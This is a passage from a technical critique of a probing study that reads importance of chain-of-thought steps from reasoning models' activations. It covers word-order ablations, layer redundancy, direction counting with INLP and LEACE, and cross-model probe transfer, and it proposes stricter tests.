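Jeong and colleagues also removed context in a less disruptive way, by keeping the passage where it was and blocking attention from its first token to the 30 tokens before it. This weakened the signal for the operation, so the earlier text contributes to that signal. Nikankin and colleagues could use the same method to block attention from a step to the question and all earlier steps, while leaving the start of the text in place. That would show how much accuracy the context adds, while avoiding the possible problem at the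 first token.

### When words do most of the work

The removability test depends on how a model uses a text that someone has edited, and this may have less to do with reasoning than one would expect. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, took finished reasoning chains, scrambled them in various ways, and asked a model for the answer. In one of their settings, on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions called MMLU-Pro, accuracy changed as follows:

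| Text given to the model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 49.9 |
| Chain with all words shuffled | 69.6 |
| Blocks of three words, shuffled | 78.3 |
| Whole sentences, shuffled | 83.5 |
| Original chain | 84.2 |

The words alone, in random order, provide 57% of the chain's benefit. The order of the sentences hardly matters. To measure the role of word order within sentences, Wang and Wei calculate how much of the remaining gap blocks of *n* words close:

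$$\mathrm{GR}(n) = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(n) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{words shuffled})}{\mathrm{Acc}(\text{sentences shuffled}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{words shuffled})}$$

For three-word blocks, this is (78.3 − 69.6)/(83.5 − 69.6), or about 0.63. The words alone are less sufficient on mathematics. In a comparable setting on hard competition problems, accuracy rises from 12.0% with only the question to 33.3% with shuffled words, 64.3% with five-word blocks, and 70.7% with the original chain.

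To test whether the model was simply finding the answer in the scrambled text, Wang and Wei removed all sentences that state an answer. This made little or no difference on the multiple-choice questions. They also replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, and the model switched to the wrong option only 6–8% of the time. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit. The words in a chain evidently help because they include intermediate results and relevant facts, not just because they fit the subject.

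Their experiment measures the benefit of a whole chain, not the importance of each step. But it closely resembles the test behind the importance labels, where a model also receives an altered chain and must answer at once. If sentence order barely matters there too, a step may be important mainly because it contains an expression found in no other remaining step. The step "That would be 500 minus 100, which is 400" would then matter because it supplies the number 400, regardless of its place in the argument.

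A simple surface feature could count the numbers and expressions that appear for the first time in a step. The eleven features in the Nikankin study include a count of numerals, but not a count of new ones or of new expressions. A classifier with this feature might close a good part of the gap to the probe. If it did, the probe's success would have a much less interesting explanation.

This is compatible with the findings of Jeong and colleagues. A model can represent a passage's function in its activations and still get most of its answer from the passage's words and numbers when it reads them later.

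### A matched-wording test for importance

Nikankin and colleagues print 60 example steps from gpt-oss-20b, and four of them contain the phrase "we need". "We need to maximize f(x) = 4(x + 7)(2 − x)" is labeled important, as is a step specifying which pairs of numbers to count. "But we need actual integer values" is labeled removable, as is a step about finding an intersection. The probe classifies three of the four correctly, but this can't be used to estimate its accuracy because the examples were chosen to include equal numbers of successes and failures. The four steps do show that the data contain similar wordings with opposite labels, which a stricter test requires.

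Such a test could work as follows:

1. Hold out whole chains, and train the probe on the rest.
2. In the held-out chains, replace every number with one placeholder and every variable with another, so that "So x = 5" and "So y = 12" become identical.
3. Within each chain, pair important and removable steps that now have the same wording.
4. Count how often the probe gives the important step of a pair the higher score.

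A method that receives only the reduced wording must score exactly 50%, counting ties as half. Pairing steps from the same chain also prevents the probe from scoring higher by recognising which chain a step belongs to. If the pairs come from many different chains, about 200 would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 60% from guessing. Nobody has counted how many important steps in the data have such a match.

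Pairs with identical wording will often be short, and in many the removable step will be a repetition. A second version of the test could therefore also match steps on position and number of new expressions. If the probe still ranked the important step higher, neither phrasing nor novelty could explain the ranking.

Misleading cues need a separate test. Researchers could train the TF-IDF classifier, find held-out steps where it is confident but wrong, and test the probe on them. A probe that relied on the same cues would score far below 50%. Label errors would distort this test more than the others, because a step that the classifier confidently gets wrong may well be mislabeled. Repeating the removal test on these steps with 20 samples instead of five would catch many such errors.

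Finally, the probe should be compared with a strong text-based model on the same pairs. This could be a different language model of about the same size, fine-tuned to predict importance from the question, the earlier steps and the step itself, with no access to what follows. If the probe did clearly better, the reasoning model's own activations would offer an advantage over the text. If the two did equally well, importance would depend on context, but any capable model could infer it from the text. Equal performance seems more likely, since activations from a second model already predict importance about as well as the original model's.

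## Measuring how widely the signal is spread

Nikankin and colleagues call importance "distributed", and their tables show how much accuracy a probe loses when it uses fewer of the model's activations. A probe on the penultimate layer alone correctly classifies 76.6% to 81.3% of held-out HARP steps, 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points below the standard probe. The table compares it with other designs they tried, all of which average over the tokens of a step.

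| Probe (accuracy on HARP, %) | gpt-oss-20b | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 14B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all layers | 73.0 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 77.6 | 75.0 |
| Linear, all layers joined | 75.0 | 77.6 | 80.4 | 79.7 | 79.2 |
| Penultimate layer only | 78.3 | 78.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 76.6 |
| MLP with 128 units, average of all layers | 79.2 | 78.8 | 81.5 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
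| MLP with 16 units, all layers joined | 78.5 | 79.5 | 82.4 | 81.9 | 80.5 |
| Standard probe: 128 units, all layers joined | 80.0 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 81.6 |

### Single layers

Nikankin and colleagues found little difference between single layers, including the penultimate one, and all of them performed worse than the full probe. On MATH-500, the penultimate layer scores 0.3 to 5.7 points below the full probe. For the three DeepSeek models, that gap is smaller than the variation between random splits of the data.

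The paper also says that combining layers is necessary to classify the most ambiguous steps. This remains a guess, because a difference in overall accuracy doesn't show which steps account for it.

Depth makes surprisingly little difference. After one layer, the model has combined the step with earlier text only once, so its activations still mostly reflect the step's own words. If probes on the very first layers come close to the others, much of the signal requires little computation. A probe on the input vectors $h_0$ would test this most directly, because these vectors are identical with and without context, and their average over a step depends only on which tokens the step contains. It would also help explain why the two smaller DeepSeek models score only about 57% on HARP steps without context. If the probe scored well above 57%, uninformative wording could not be the reason for the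 low score.

### Redundant and complementary layers

Layers that all carry the same information are *redundant*, but pooling them can still average out errors. Suppose that each layer gives one score per step, and that the scores of important and removable steps follow two bell curves whose centres lie one standard deviation apart. The best threshold on a single layer is then right Φ(0.5) = 69% of the time. Now average *L* such layers, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two. The distance between the curves becomes

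$$d_L = \sqrt{\frac{L}{1+(L-1)\rho}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi(d_L/2)$$

If four layers make independent errors (ρ = 0), the distance doubles to 2 and accuracy rises to 84%. If all four make the same errors (ρ = 1), accuracy stays at 69%. Single-layer scores can't distinguish the two cases, because each layer scores 69% on its own in both.

The same formula also works in reverse on the real results. For DeepSeek-7B, the penultimate layer's 79.3% corresponds to a distance of 1.63, and the full probe's 82.5% to 1.87. The squared ratio of these distances is about 1.3, so the full probe does as well as an average of 1.3 independent layers would. Across the five models, this number ranges from 1.1 to 1.5, although each model has at least 24 layers. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the penultimate layer is typical and that the whole gain comes from averaging out errors, but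 it suggests that the layers are highly redundant, as expected when each layer only adds to a running total.

The layers may instead be *complementary*, meaning that they carry different information. For example, one layer might indicate whether a step repeats an earlier line, and another whether it states something the problem asked for. Pooling the layers would then help even if none of them contained any noise.

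Averaging the layers before training the probe partly tests whether the probe needs layer-specific information, because the average hides what each layer contributed. If the probe needs that information, its accuracy should fall. On HARP, an MLP trained on the average does 0.8 to 2.2 points worse than the standard probe. For gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-7B and Olmo 3, it still keeps more than half of the standard probe's gain over the penultimate layer, but for DeepSeek-14B it does worse than the penultimate layer alone. Most of the signal therefore seems to be redundant across layers, perhaps with a small part that differs between them.

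### Signal strength at different depths

An average over layers gives more weight to layers with larger activations, which tend to be the late ones. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the length of the activation vectors in several Qwen3 models. Their length stayed fairly low and stable through the early and middle layers, then rose sharply over roughly the last quarter. If the models in the Nikankin study behave similarly, the probe on averaged layers is largely a probe on late layers. Rescaling every layer's vectors to the same length before averaging would remove this problem.

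To find features related to reasoning, Zhang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder at each layer, a network that represents activations using a few features from a large learned set. They had the models answer questions with and without a chain of thought, and selected the features whose activity increased most when the model wrote one. The five strongest of these features were far more active in late layers than in early ones. They conclude that reasoning is not spread evenly across the network.

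Zhang and colleagues compare text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't, while the study that found importance about equally readable at every depth compares important and removable steps within a reasoning chain. Because the studies measure different things, their results don't necessarily conflict.

A signal can also be stronger without being easier to read. Suppose important and removable steps project to +1 and −1 at layer 5, with noise of standard deviation 1, and to +10 and −10 at layer 25, with noise of standard deviation 10. The signal is ten times stronger at layer 25, but so is the noise, so a probe is right 84% of the time at either layer. Since all activations grow towards the end of the network, features there may look strong partly because of this growth. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, the activity of the reasoning features and the length of the activation vectors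 have a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 across layers.

### Token positions

The evidence on token positions is harder to interpret. The probes on a step's first, middle or last token also received only one layer, so the missing tokens alone may not explain why they were less accurate than the full probe. A probe on the last token at all layers would separate the effect of missing tokens from that of missing layers.

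Probes work well on averaged activations, which suggests that the signal isn't confined to a single token. Suppose only one token in a 20-token step carried the signal, strongly enough for a probe on that token to be right 84% of the time. If the noise at the 20 tokens were independent and equally large, averaging would divide the distance between the two classes, relative to the noise, by √20, or about 4.5, and accuracy would drop to 59%. The real probes are much more accurate than that on averaged activations.

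Averaging discards the order of the tokens, which could matter. Nikankin and colleagues also tried small transformer encoders that received every token at every layer separately. These did worse than the simpler probes and took much more compute to train. Either the order adds little, or there were too few labelled steps for such a flexible probe to learn from.

### How far one direction goes

The linear probe on the joined layers uses a single direction in the space of all layers together, and it scores 75.0% to 80.4% on HARP. The linear probe on the averaged layers is stricter still, because it applies the same *d* weights at every layer:

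$$w^\top\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}h_\ell\right) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}w^\top h_\ell$$

A single direction in the residual stream, shared by all layers, scores 73.0% to 77.8%. It achieves 77% to 86% of the standard probe's improvement over the 50% expected from guessing.

An MLP probe with 16 hidden units can use at most 16 directions, yet it scores within 1.5 points of the standard probe on HARP for every model. Increasing the hidden units from 128 to 1,024 or 4,096 changes accuracy by no more than 0.6 points. Neither result suggests that the signal needs hundreds of directions.

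One direction might still be enough to encode importance, despite the remaining gap of 2.1 to 5.0 points between the linear probe and the standard probe. Important steps might lie in the middle of that direction, with removable steps at both ends. A linear probe can set only one cutoff, while an MLP can combine two hidden units that use the same direction to mark out the middle range.

Overfitting may also lower the linear probe's score. For DeepSeek-7B, the probe has about 100,000 weights but is trained on only around 17,600 reasoning steps, so many different directions can probably fit the training labels perfectly. The one it learns may not be the best, so its score is a lower limit on what a single direction can achieve.

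These results support spread over layers, but they don't show that the signal requires many directions.

### What it means to count directions

A linear probe for a yes-or-no label always uses one direction, however many weights it has, which makes it hard to count the directions that encode the label. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) appears to overlook this. It compared single directions with a 1,024-dimensional probe for distinguishing reasoning from factual recall, found that their accuracies on 400 examples matched to four decimal places, and took the match as evidence against an encoding in several directions. But if the larger probe is linear, as the description suggests, it also uses only one direction. The match shows that simple ways of finding a direction work well, but a second direction could exist without affecting the comparison.

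Deleting a single direction is also enough to hide a yes-or-no label from linear probes. If that direction connects the average activation for important steps with the average for removable steps, deleting it makes the two averages equal. A logistic probe trained on the edited activations can then do no better than assign every step the same probability, no matter how complicated the original encoding was.

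A more useful count comes from Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. They define the *sufficient linear dimension* as the smallest number of projections that leave the rest of the activation with nothing more to reveal about the label. In symbols, it is the smallest *k* for which some $d \times k$ matrix *W* satisfies

$$z \perp h \mid W^\top h$$

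where *z* is the label and ⊥ stands for statistical independence.

Two small cases show how the usual tests compare with this definition. Both use activations with only two values, $h_1$ and $h_2$.

- **Mixed case:** *S* and *N* are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, and the activation is (*S* + *N*, *N*). A step is important when *S* is positive. Since *S* = $h_1 - h_2$, one direction is enough.
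- **Same-sign case:** $h_1$ and $h_2$ are independent and come from the same bell curve. A step is important when they have the same sign, so a perfect reading takes two directions.

| Test | Mixed case | Same-sign case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct number of directions | 1 | 2 |
| Rank-limited MLP probe | 1 | 2 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 2 | 0 |
| LEACE | 1 | 0 |
| Sparse linear probe (counts coordinates) | 2 | 0 |

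### Rank-limited probes

A rank-limited probe first reduces the activation to *k* projections and then passes them to a small network *g*:

$$p = \sigma\left(g(W^\top h)\right), \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times k}$$

Researchers increase *k* until accuracy on held-out steps stops improving. In the same-sign case, a probe that uses only the direction $h_1 + h_2$ is right 75% of the time, because two numbers with a large positive or negative sum usually have the same sign. A probe that uses both directions can be right every time.

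With real data, the curve rarely has such a clear end. *Beyond Language* (2026) varied the size of a subspace meant to capture concepts independently of the format in which a problem appears. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score for how well the activations reflect the concepts was 0.265 with one dimension, 0.354 with five, 0.368 with ten and 0.374 with seventeen. Five dimensions give 95% of the seventeen-dimension score and ten give 98%, so the number of dimensions depends on the chosen cutoff.

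Overfitting can make the count too low, because every extra projection adds *d* weights to train. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how eleven models represent whether an answer is correct. It used partial least squares, which picks directions by how strongly the projections vary with the label. Detection was best with two to eight dimensions and got worse with more. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. Cho and colleagues argue that extra dimensions would do no harm if the signal were widely spread. With limited labels, however, a direction that carries a weak but real signal can still add more noise than information.

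The signal may need even fewer directions than the two to eight they counted. They report that the best boundary between correct and incorrect answers within the subspace is a flat one between the two class averages, which depends on a single direction. Partial least squares may just need several components to construct that direction accurately. They also tried classifiers that can draw curved boundaries, and these performed within 0.02 of the linear probe. This similar performance is better evidence for a simple encoding than the number of components.

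### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection to remove protected attributes, such as gender, from a model's activations. It trains a linear probe, deletes the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and so on. If $\hat w_k$ is the direction of the *k*-th probe, scaled to length 1, each round computes

$$h^{(k+1)} = \left(I - \hat w_k\hat w_k^\top\right)h^{(k)}$$

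The procedure ends when a new probe does no better than always predicting the more common label (*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, 2023). The number of rounds may not equal the number of directions that encode the concept.

In the mixed case, this procedure counts too many directions. The first probe finds $h_1 - h_2$, which equals *S*. Deleting that direction leaves the one at right angles to it, $h_1 + h_2 = S + 2N$. This sum still contains *S*, so a second probe predicts the label correctly about 65% of the time, and the procedure needs another round. If the activation were (*S*, *N*), one round would be enough. The two versions contain the same information and allow the same predictions, but the procedure counts two directions in the mixed version because its values are correlated.

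Jin and colleagues prove that any nonzero amount of this mixing raises the count from one to two. They also simulated a procedure that other researchers had used on video models. The simulated activations had four values, the target took two directions to describe, and each round deleted two directions. Without mixing, all 20 runs ended after one round. With mixing, runs were capped at eight rounds and lasted 5.75 on average, so the average run nominally deleted more than the four directions the activations have.

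Features in a language model are usually correlated, so a long series of successful probes for importance would be weak evidence of how many directions encode it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found that the signal usually survives the deletion of one direction in small models that track a running state, such as how many brackets are open. Jiang deleted one direction and retrained the probe in 60 runs, and in 58 of them its accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the original.

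Jiang illustrates this with an activation that stores the label twice, *h* = (*y*, *y*). Deleting the first coordinate leaves the copy in the second. But deleting the direction (1, 1) would remove both copies, so even here the number of rounds depends on which direction the probe finds.

The procedure fails in the opposite way in the same-sign case. No linear probe can do better than guessing there, so the procedure stops before its first deletion and returns a count of zero directions, even though an MLP can predict the label perfectly.

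### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) avoids repeated deletions by calculating the smallest change that removes all linear information about a label. Let *c* contain the covariance of each activation value with the label, and let Σ and μ be the covariance matrix and the mean of the activations. For a yes-or-no label and an invertible Σ, the formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{c\,c^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c}$$

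In the mixed case, only the first value is correlated with the label, so *c* is proportional to (1, 0). The formula subtracts $h_1 - h_2$, which is *S*, from the first value, leaving (*N*, *N*), which contains no information about the label. LEACE can remove all of that information in one step because it takes the correlations between the values into account.

LEACE can't show how many directions carry the signal, because it removes at most one direction when the label is binary (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026). *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as a contest between a linear predictor and a deletion of limited rank. RLACE has the same underlying problem, since removing one well-chosen direction is always enough to defeat linear probes.

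LEACE is more useful for testing for a nonlinear signal. Researchers could use it to remove linear information about importance from the activations, then train an MLP probe on the result. If the MLP still predicted importance better than guessing on new steps, some of the signal would be nonlinear. In the same-sign case, LEACE changes nothing, and the MLP's accuracy stays at 100%.

A poor estimate of the means and covariances could produce the same result. Jin and colleagues simulated activations with 1,024 values, only one of which determined the label, and removed the difference between the class averages. When they estimated this difference from 100 examples, a new probe trained on the erased data still reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.88. With 8,000 examples, the area fell to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The test looks feasible for importance on a single layer of DeepSeek-7B, which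 has 3,584 values and about 17,600 training steps. It would not work on the joined layers, because they have more values than there are training steps.

A single projection can also help distinguish important steps from removable ones when their averages are equal. Suppose removable steps always project to 0, while important steps project to −1 two thirds of the time and to +2 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so LEACE leaves the projection alone and a logistic probe learns nothing from it. But the rule "important if below −0.5" correctly classifies 83% of a balanced set. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about rankings, which can remain informative after the averages are made equal.

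### Sparse probes

A sparse probe limits how many activation values may have a nonzero weight. The usual method adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\; \mathrm{loss}(w,b) + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

A larger λ sets more weights to zero. The number of nonzero weights is the number of coordinates the probe uses, but a single direction, such as (1, 1, …, 1), can use every coordinate. In the mixed case, a sparse probe needs both values to calculate $h_1 - h_2$. When two values are nearly copies of each other, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and which one it keeps may change with the training data.

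A variant of this penalty could say more about layers. With $w_\ell$ for the weights at layer ℓ, one replaces the sum over single weights by

$$\lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert w_\ell\rVert_2$$

which removes whole layers at a time. Plotting accuracy against the number of remaining layers would show directly how many a linear probe needs. If layers are redundant, the selected layers should vary between splits of the data while their number stays small.

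### Evidence from other concepts

No published study appears to have applied these counting or erasure tests to the importance of reasoning steps. Results for other concepts vary too much to predict the outcome.

Concreteness seems to need only one dimension. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) separated literal from figurative uses of nouns with a single direction in late layers, and using two, three or four dimensions made the separation worse.

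*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found a direction that tracks a running count, but changing the activations along it left the models' answers essentially unchanged. Getting 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation took between 8 and 32 directions. A concept can therefore be readable from one direction while the model's answer depends on many, and no probe on unmodified activations can detect the difference.

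The relevant direction may also vary between problems. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) transfers activations from a reasoning chain into another run of the model, sorts them by outcome, and calculates a separate direction for each question. The encoding of importance can't be entirely specific to each problem, because one linear probe scores 75% to 80% across thousands of steps from hundreds of HARP problems. But algebra and geometry could still have somewhat different directions, and an MLP probe could use both by first detecting the type of problem.

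A rank-limited probe could test these possibilities with the existing data. Researchers would take one layer, hold out whole chains, and compare *k* = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 while keeping the network *g* the same size. If *k* = 1 already matched the MLP, the MLP's advantage over a linear probe would come from a curved relationship along one direction. If accuracy rose with *k* on mixed problems but not on algebra alone, the extra directions would probably distinguish types of problem. If it also rose on algebra alone, that would be the first good evidence that reading importance itself requires several directions.

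## Comparing the encoding across models

Two models can encode the same steps as important in different ways, so comparing them requires two tests. In the first, researchers train a separate probe on each model and check whether the probes predict the same labels. In the second, they check whether a probe trained on one model works on another without retraining.

Nikankin and colleagues ran both tests, with very different results on HARP:

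| How the probe is used | Layers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and used on the same model | All | 80.0–82.5 |
| Newly trained on another model's activations | All | About the same |
| Trained and used on the same model | Penultimate | 76.6–81.3 |
| Moved from one DeepSeek model to another | Penultimate | 67.8–68.8 |
| Moved to a model from a different family | Penultimate | 50.1–66.5 |

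### Training a new probe on another model

In the first test, one model (the *writer*) wrote a reasoning chain, and another (the *reader*) received the question and that chain as ordinary text. A new MLP probe was then trained to predict the writer's labels from the reader's activations. For every pair of models, this probe was about as accurate as one trained on the writer's own activations.

A model can therefore encode the importance of steps in a reasoning chain it did not write. Nikankin and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that models explain their own computations better than other models can. If models have a similar advantage in encoding the importance of their own steps, it is too small to show up here.

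The labels describe which steps the writer needs. The largest DeepSeek model can presumably fill gaps in a chain that the smallest one can't, yet its activations predict which steps the smallest one needs. The probe may therefore be detecting a step's general role in a solution, such as whether it states a new result. To test this, researchers could prune the same chain once for each model and look at the steps where the two sets of labels disagree. If the reader's activations predicted the reader's labels better than the writer's on those steps, they would contain information about what the reader needs.

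The result could also help someone who can see a closed model's chain but not its activations. They could run the text through a small open model and probe that model's activations instead. They would still need importance labels for the closed model's steps, or evidence that a probe trained on chains written by one model also works on chains written by another.

### What agreement between probes shows

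Nikankin and colleagues also measured the *agreement ratio*, the share of steps that the writer's probe and the reader's probe classify identically. They describe it as high for all pairs. Some agreement is inevitable when both probes are fairly accurate. If their accuracies are *a* and *b* and their errors are independent,

$$\text{agreement} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Two probes that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of steps if their errors were independent, so the baseline for agreement is 68% rather than 50%.

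If two probes agree more often than they would with independent errors, they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each probe is 80% accurate and they agree on 90% of steps. Since they are equally accurate, each is wrong on half of the 10% where they disagree. Those steps account for 5 of the first probe's 20 percentage points of error, so the second probe shares the remaining 15, or three quarters of the first probe's errors. With independent errors, it would share only a fifth.

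Probes trained on different models can make the same mistakes for reasons unrelated to how the models encode importance. If 10% of the labels were wrong, two probes that identified every important step correctly would each score 90% and agree on every step. Two probes could also be misled by the same word, such as "wait" at the start of a step that turns out to be important. High agreement therefore doesn't show that two models encode importance in the same form, or even that the probes detect importance itself.

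### A model with random weights

As a baseline, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the reader with a model that had the writer's architecture but random weights. A probe on its activations was less accurate than the other probes but still did better than guessing.

An untrained model can still help predict importance because it turns each token into its own vector, and random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another. The average over a step therefore preserves a rough record of which tokens the step contains, much like a count of each word. The attention modules also mix in earlier text, more or less indiscriminately, so the probe acts as a text classifier with an imprecise record of the context.

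The gap between this baseline and the trained readers shows that training a language model makes importance easier to extract. It doesn't show which part of the training matters, because all five trained readers are reasoning models. Testing the ordinary Qwen models from which DeepSeek made three of them would help answer this. If a probe did just as well on those, the signal would come from general knowledge of language and mathematics, with little added by learning to write long reasoning chains.

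### Do the chains themselves transfer?

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, studied a related behavioural question, whether one model's chain leads other models to the same answer. They used five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A separate language model removed any explicit statement of the answer from one model's chain, and they then put the chain in place of another model's own reasoning.

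On MedCalc-Bench, where models calculate a clinical value from a patient's notes, sharing chains raised agreement between the models' answers from 25% to 66%. The effect was smaller on Instruction Induction, where models infer the instruction behind five examples. Agreement there rose from 54% to 62% when the models shared a chain assembled sentence by sentence from several models.

The models also agreed more often on wrong answers. On the medical problems, gpt-oss-20b was right 45% of the time without reasoning but only 24% of the time when given a reasoning chain from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Chains from gpt-oss-20b raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 18% to 44%.

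Models use the content of one another's chains, including the errors, so it is less surprising that their activations contain similar information about each step. But Pal and colleagues compared the final answers models gave after reading whole chains, and two models could reach the same answer from the same chain while relying on different steps. Some of the agreement may also come from copying, since a chain can still contain the calculation that produces the answer after the stated answer is removed.

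### Moving a probe with a linear map

A probe trained on one model can't simply be applied to another. The two models may have different hidden sizes, and even when the sizes match, the 17th activation value in one has no particular relation to the 17th in the other. Nikankin and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map *M* between the penultimate layers of two models, A and B. With $h_A$ and $h_B$ for the activations of the same text, the aim is

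$$M h_A \approx h_B, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad p = \mathrm{probe}_B(M h_A)$$

would be a good estimate of importance.

The probes became much less accurate, even though the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the real ones was at least 0.98 out of a possible 1. Between DeepSeek models, the probes kept only about 60% of their usual improvement over guessing. Across model families, the worst result was 50.1%, which is no better than chance.

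### How a high cosine can hide a lost signal

Suppose that activations in model B have only two values. Every important step has the activation (10, 1) and every removable step has (10, −1). The probe calls a step important if the second value is positive, so it is always right. Here are two maps from model A that look good and ruin the probe:

| | Important step | Removable step | Lowest cosine | Probe accuracy |
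|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 1 | 100% |
| Map that loses the signal | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0.995 | 50% |
| Map that shifts the signal | (10, 3) | (10, 1) | 0.980 | 50% |

The first map gives the same output for every step, so no probe could recover the label. Its cosine is still

$$\frac{10\times10 + 1\times0}{\sqrt{10^2+1^2}\;\sqrt{10^2+0^2}} = \frac{100}{100.5} \approx 0.995$$

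because the large value that all steps share dominates the calculation. A cosine of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of about 11.5 degrees, which leaves room for an error of up to 20% of the vector's length. The entire importance signal in this example is only 10% of that length.

Subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine would reveal the problem. The real activations would become (0, 1) and (0, −1), while the mapped ones would both become (0, 0), so the map would explain none of the variation between steps. Activations in language models often share a large common component, so this correction could matter a lot in practice.

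The second map fully preserves the signal. The probe fails only because its cutoff is still at 0, and moving the cutoff to 2 would restore perfect accuracy. The area under the ROC curve would reveal such a shift because it doesn't depend on the cutoff.

### A bad map or a different encoding?

One of two possible explanations for the drop in accuracy is that the map lost the directions that encode importance, as in the first example. This can happen if the fit penalises large weights or stops early, because it then tends to reproduce the largest variations and neglect small ones. Plain least squares need not have this problem, because it predicts each direction separately.

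The other is that the models encode importance in forms that no linear map can connect. Let *y* be +1 for important steps and −1 for removable ones, and let *u* be +1 or −1 depending on some unrelated property, such as whether the step contains a fraction. Suppose the activations are

$$h_A = (10,\, u,\, y), \qquad h_B = (10,\, u,\, uy)$$

An MLP probe on model B can recover importance perfectly by checking whether the last two values have the same sign. But if *u* and *y* are independent, their product *uy* is uncorrelated with both, so the best linear prediction of *uy* from them is 0. The mapped activation is therefore (10, *u*, 0), which has a cosine of 0.995 with model B's real activation but contains no information about importance.

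Real models are unlikely to be this extreme. Linear probes recover most of the signal in each model, so a linear map should transfer at least part of it. For the pairs close to 50%, a poor map or a shifted cutoff seems more likely than a completely different encoding. The DeepSeek pairs keep more than half of the signal, and either explanation could account for the loss of the rest.

Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by fitting a new map that only has to reproduce the projections model B's probe uses. They would try a linear map first, then a small nonlinear network. If the linear map restored the accuracy, the loss came from the original map. If only the network restored it, the models probably encode importance in different forms.

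The fit must not use the importance labels. Moving a linear probe with weights *w* amounts to using a linear probe on model A, because

$$w^\top (M h_A) = (M^\top w)^\top h_A$$

If we use the labels to choose *M*, we can make $M^\top w$ the best direction in model A. The probe would then appear to transfer no matter how differently the two models encoded importance.

### Where linear maps have worked

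Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They fitted maps between smaller and larger models within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. Each map is a matrix plus an offset. They trained the maps in both directions together, with a penalty if activations changed after being mapped to the other model and back. They also searched the larger model for the layer that best matched the chosen layer of the smaller one.

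Researchers trained probes on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and applied them to linearly mapped activations from one with 160 million. Averaged over eight yes-or-no tasks, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. So a linear map can preserve the information a probe uses, at least between two small models trained on the same data.

Even within a family, though, the maps lose information. When Chen and colleagues fed mapped activations from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model into the later layers of the 9-billion-parameter one, the loss on predicting the next token was 39% higher than for the larger model on its own. With the same two models, they also transferred directions that make a model respond in a particular language. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others. So a map that preserves one concept may not preserve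 another, such as importance.

### A change in the abstract

The first version of the abstract for the paper by Nikankin and colleagues claimed that the representation of importance "generalizes across models", and the conference listing still has that wording. The current abstract says instead that the representations in different models "yield high agreement on which steps are important". This describes the evidence better, because the newly trained probes measured agreement.

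The correction is incomplete, because the conclusion of the current version still calls the signals "transferable across models". On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues go further. They argue that if importance were a quirk of one model, probes trained on that model would not transfer to another, and they report finding the opposite. However, the experiment they cite as support used newly trained probes, and the probes they moved from one model to another did much worse.

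## Identifying what the probe has found

Accurate predictions don't show which concept a probe detects. Suppose a probe detects only whether a step states a new number, and does so without error. If 80% of important steps and 20% of removable steps state one, this probe is right on 80% of a balanced data set, about as often as the real probes. In general, a perfect detector of some other property *R* has an accuracy of

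$$\tfrac12\left[P(R\mid\text{important}) + 1 - P(R\mid\text{removable})\right]$$

so any property that is 60 percentage points more common among important steps would do. The regression on surface features did much worse than the probes, which makes a simple property of the wording unlikely. Properties of the reasoning itself are harder to rule out.

| What the probe might detect | A test that would separate it from importance |
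|---|---|
| Answer commitment: the model has settled on an answer | Force an answer before each step and compare steps where the model is equally confident |
| Expected correctness: the model is likely to be right | Run rollouts from before each step and compare steps with equal success rates |
| Type of operation, such as planning or arithmetic | Compare important and removable steps that perform the same operation |
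| Phase: setting up, working out, checking | Compare steps from the same phase |
| Novelty: the step adds something the chain has not yet stated | Compare steps with equal numbers of new values and expressions |
| Difficulty: the step's result is hard to produce | Delete the step, ask for its result at once and compare steps with equal success rates |

Difficulty is only partly a rival explanation for the probe's results, because it contributes to importance. Under removability, a step is important if the model can't do without it, and a result is hard to do without if the model can't recompute it when needed. A probe that detected only difficulty would miss the other component of importance, which is whether anything depends on the result.

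### Signs that the model has an answer

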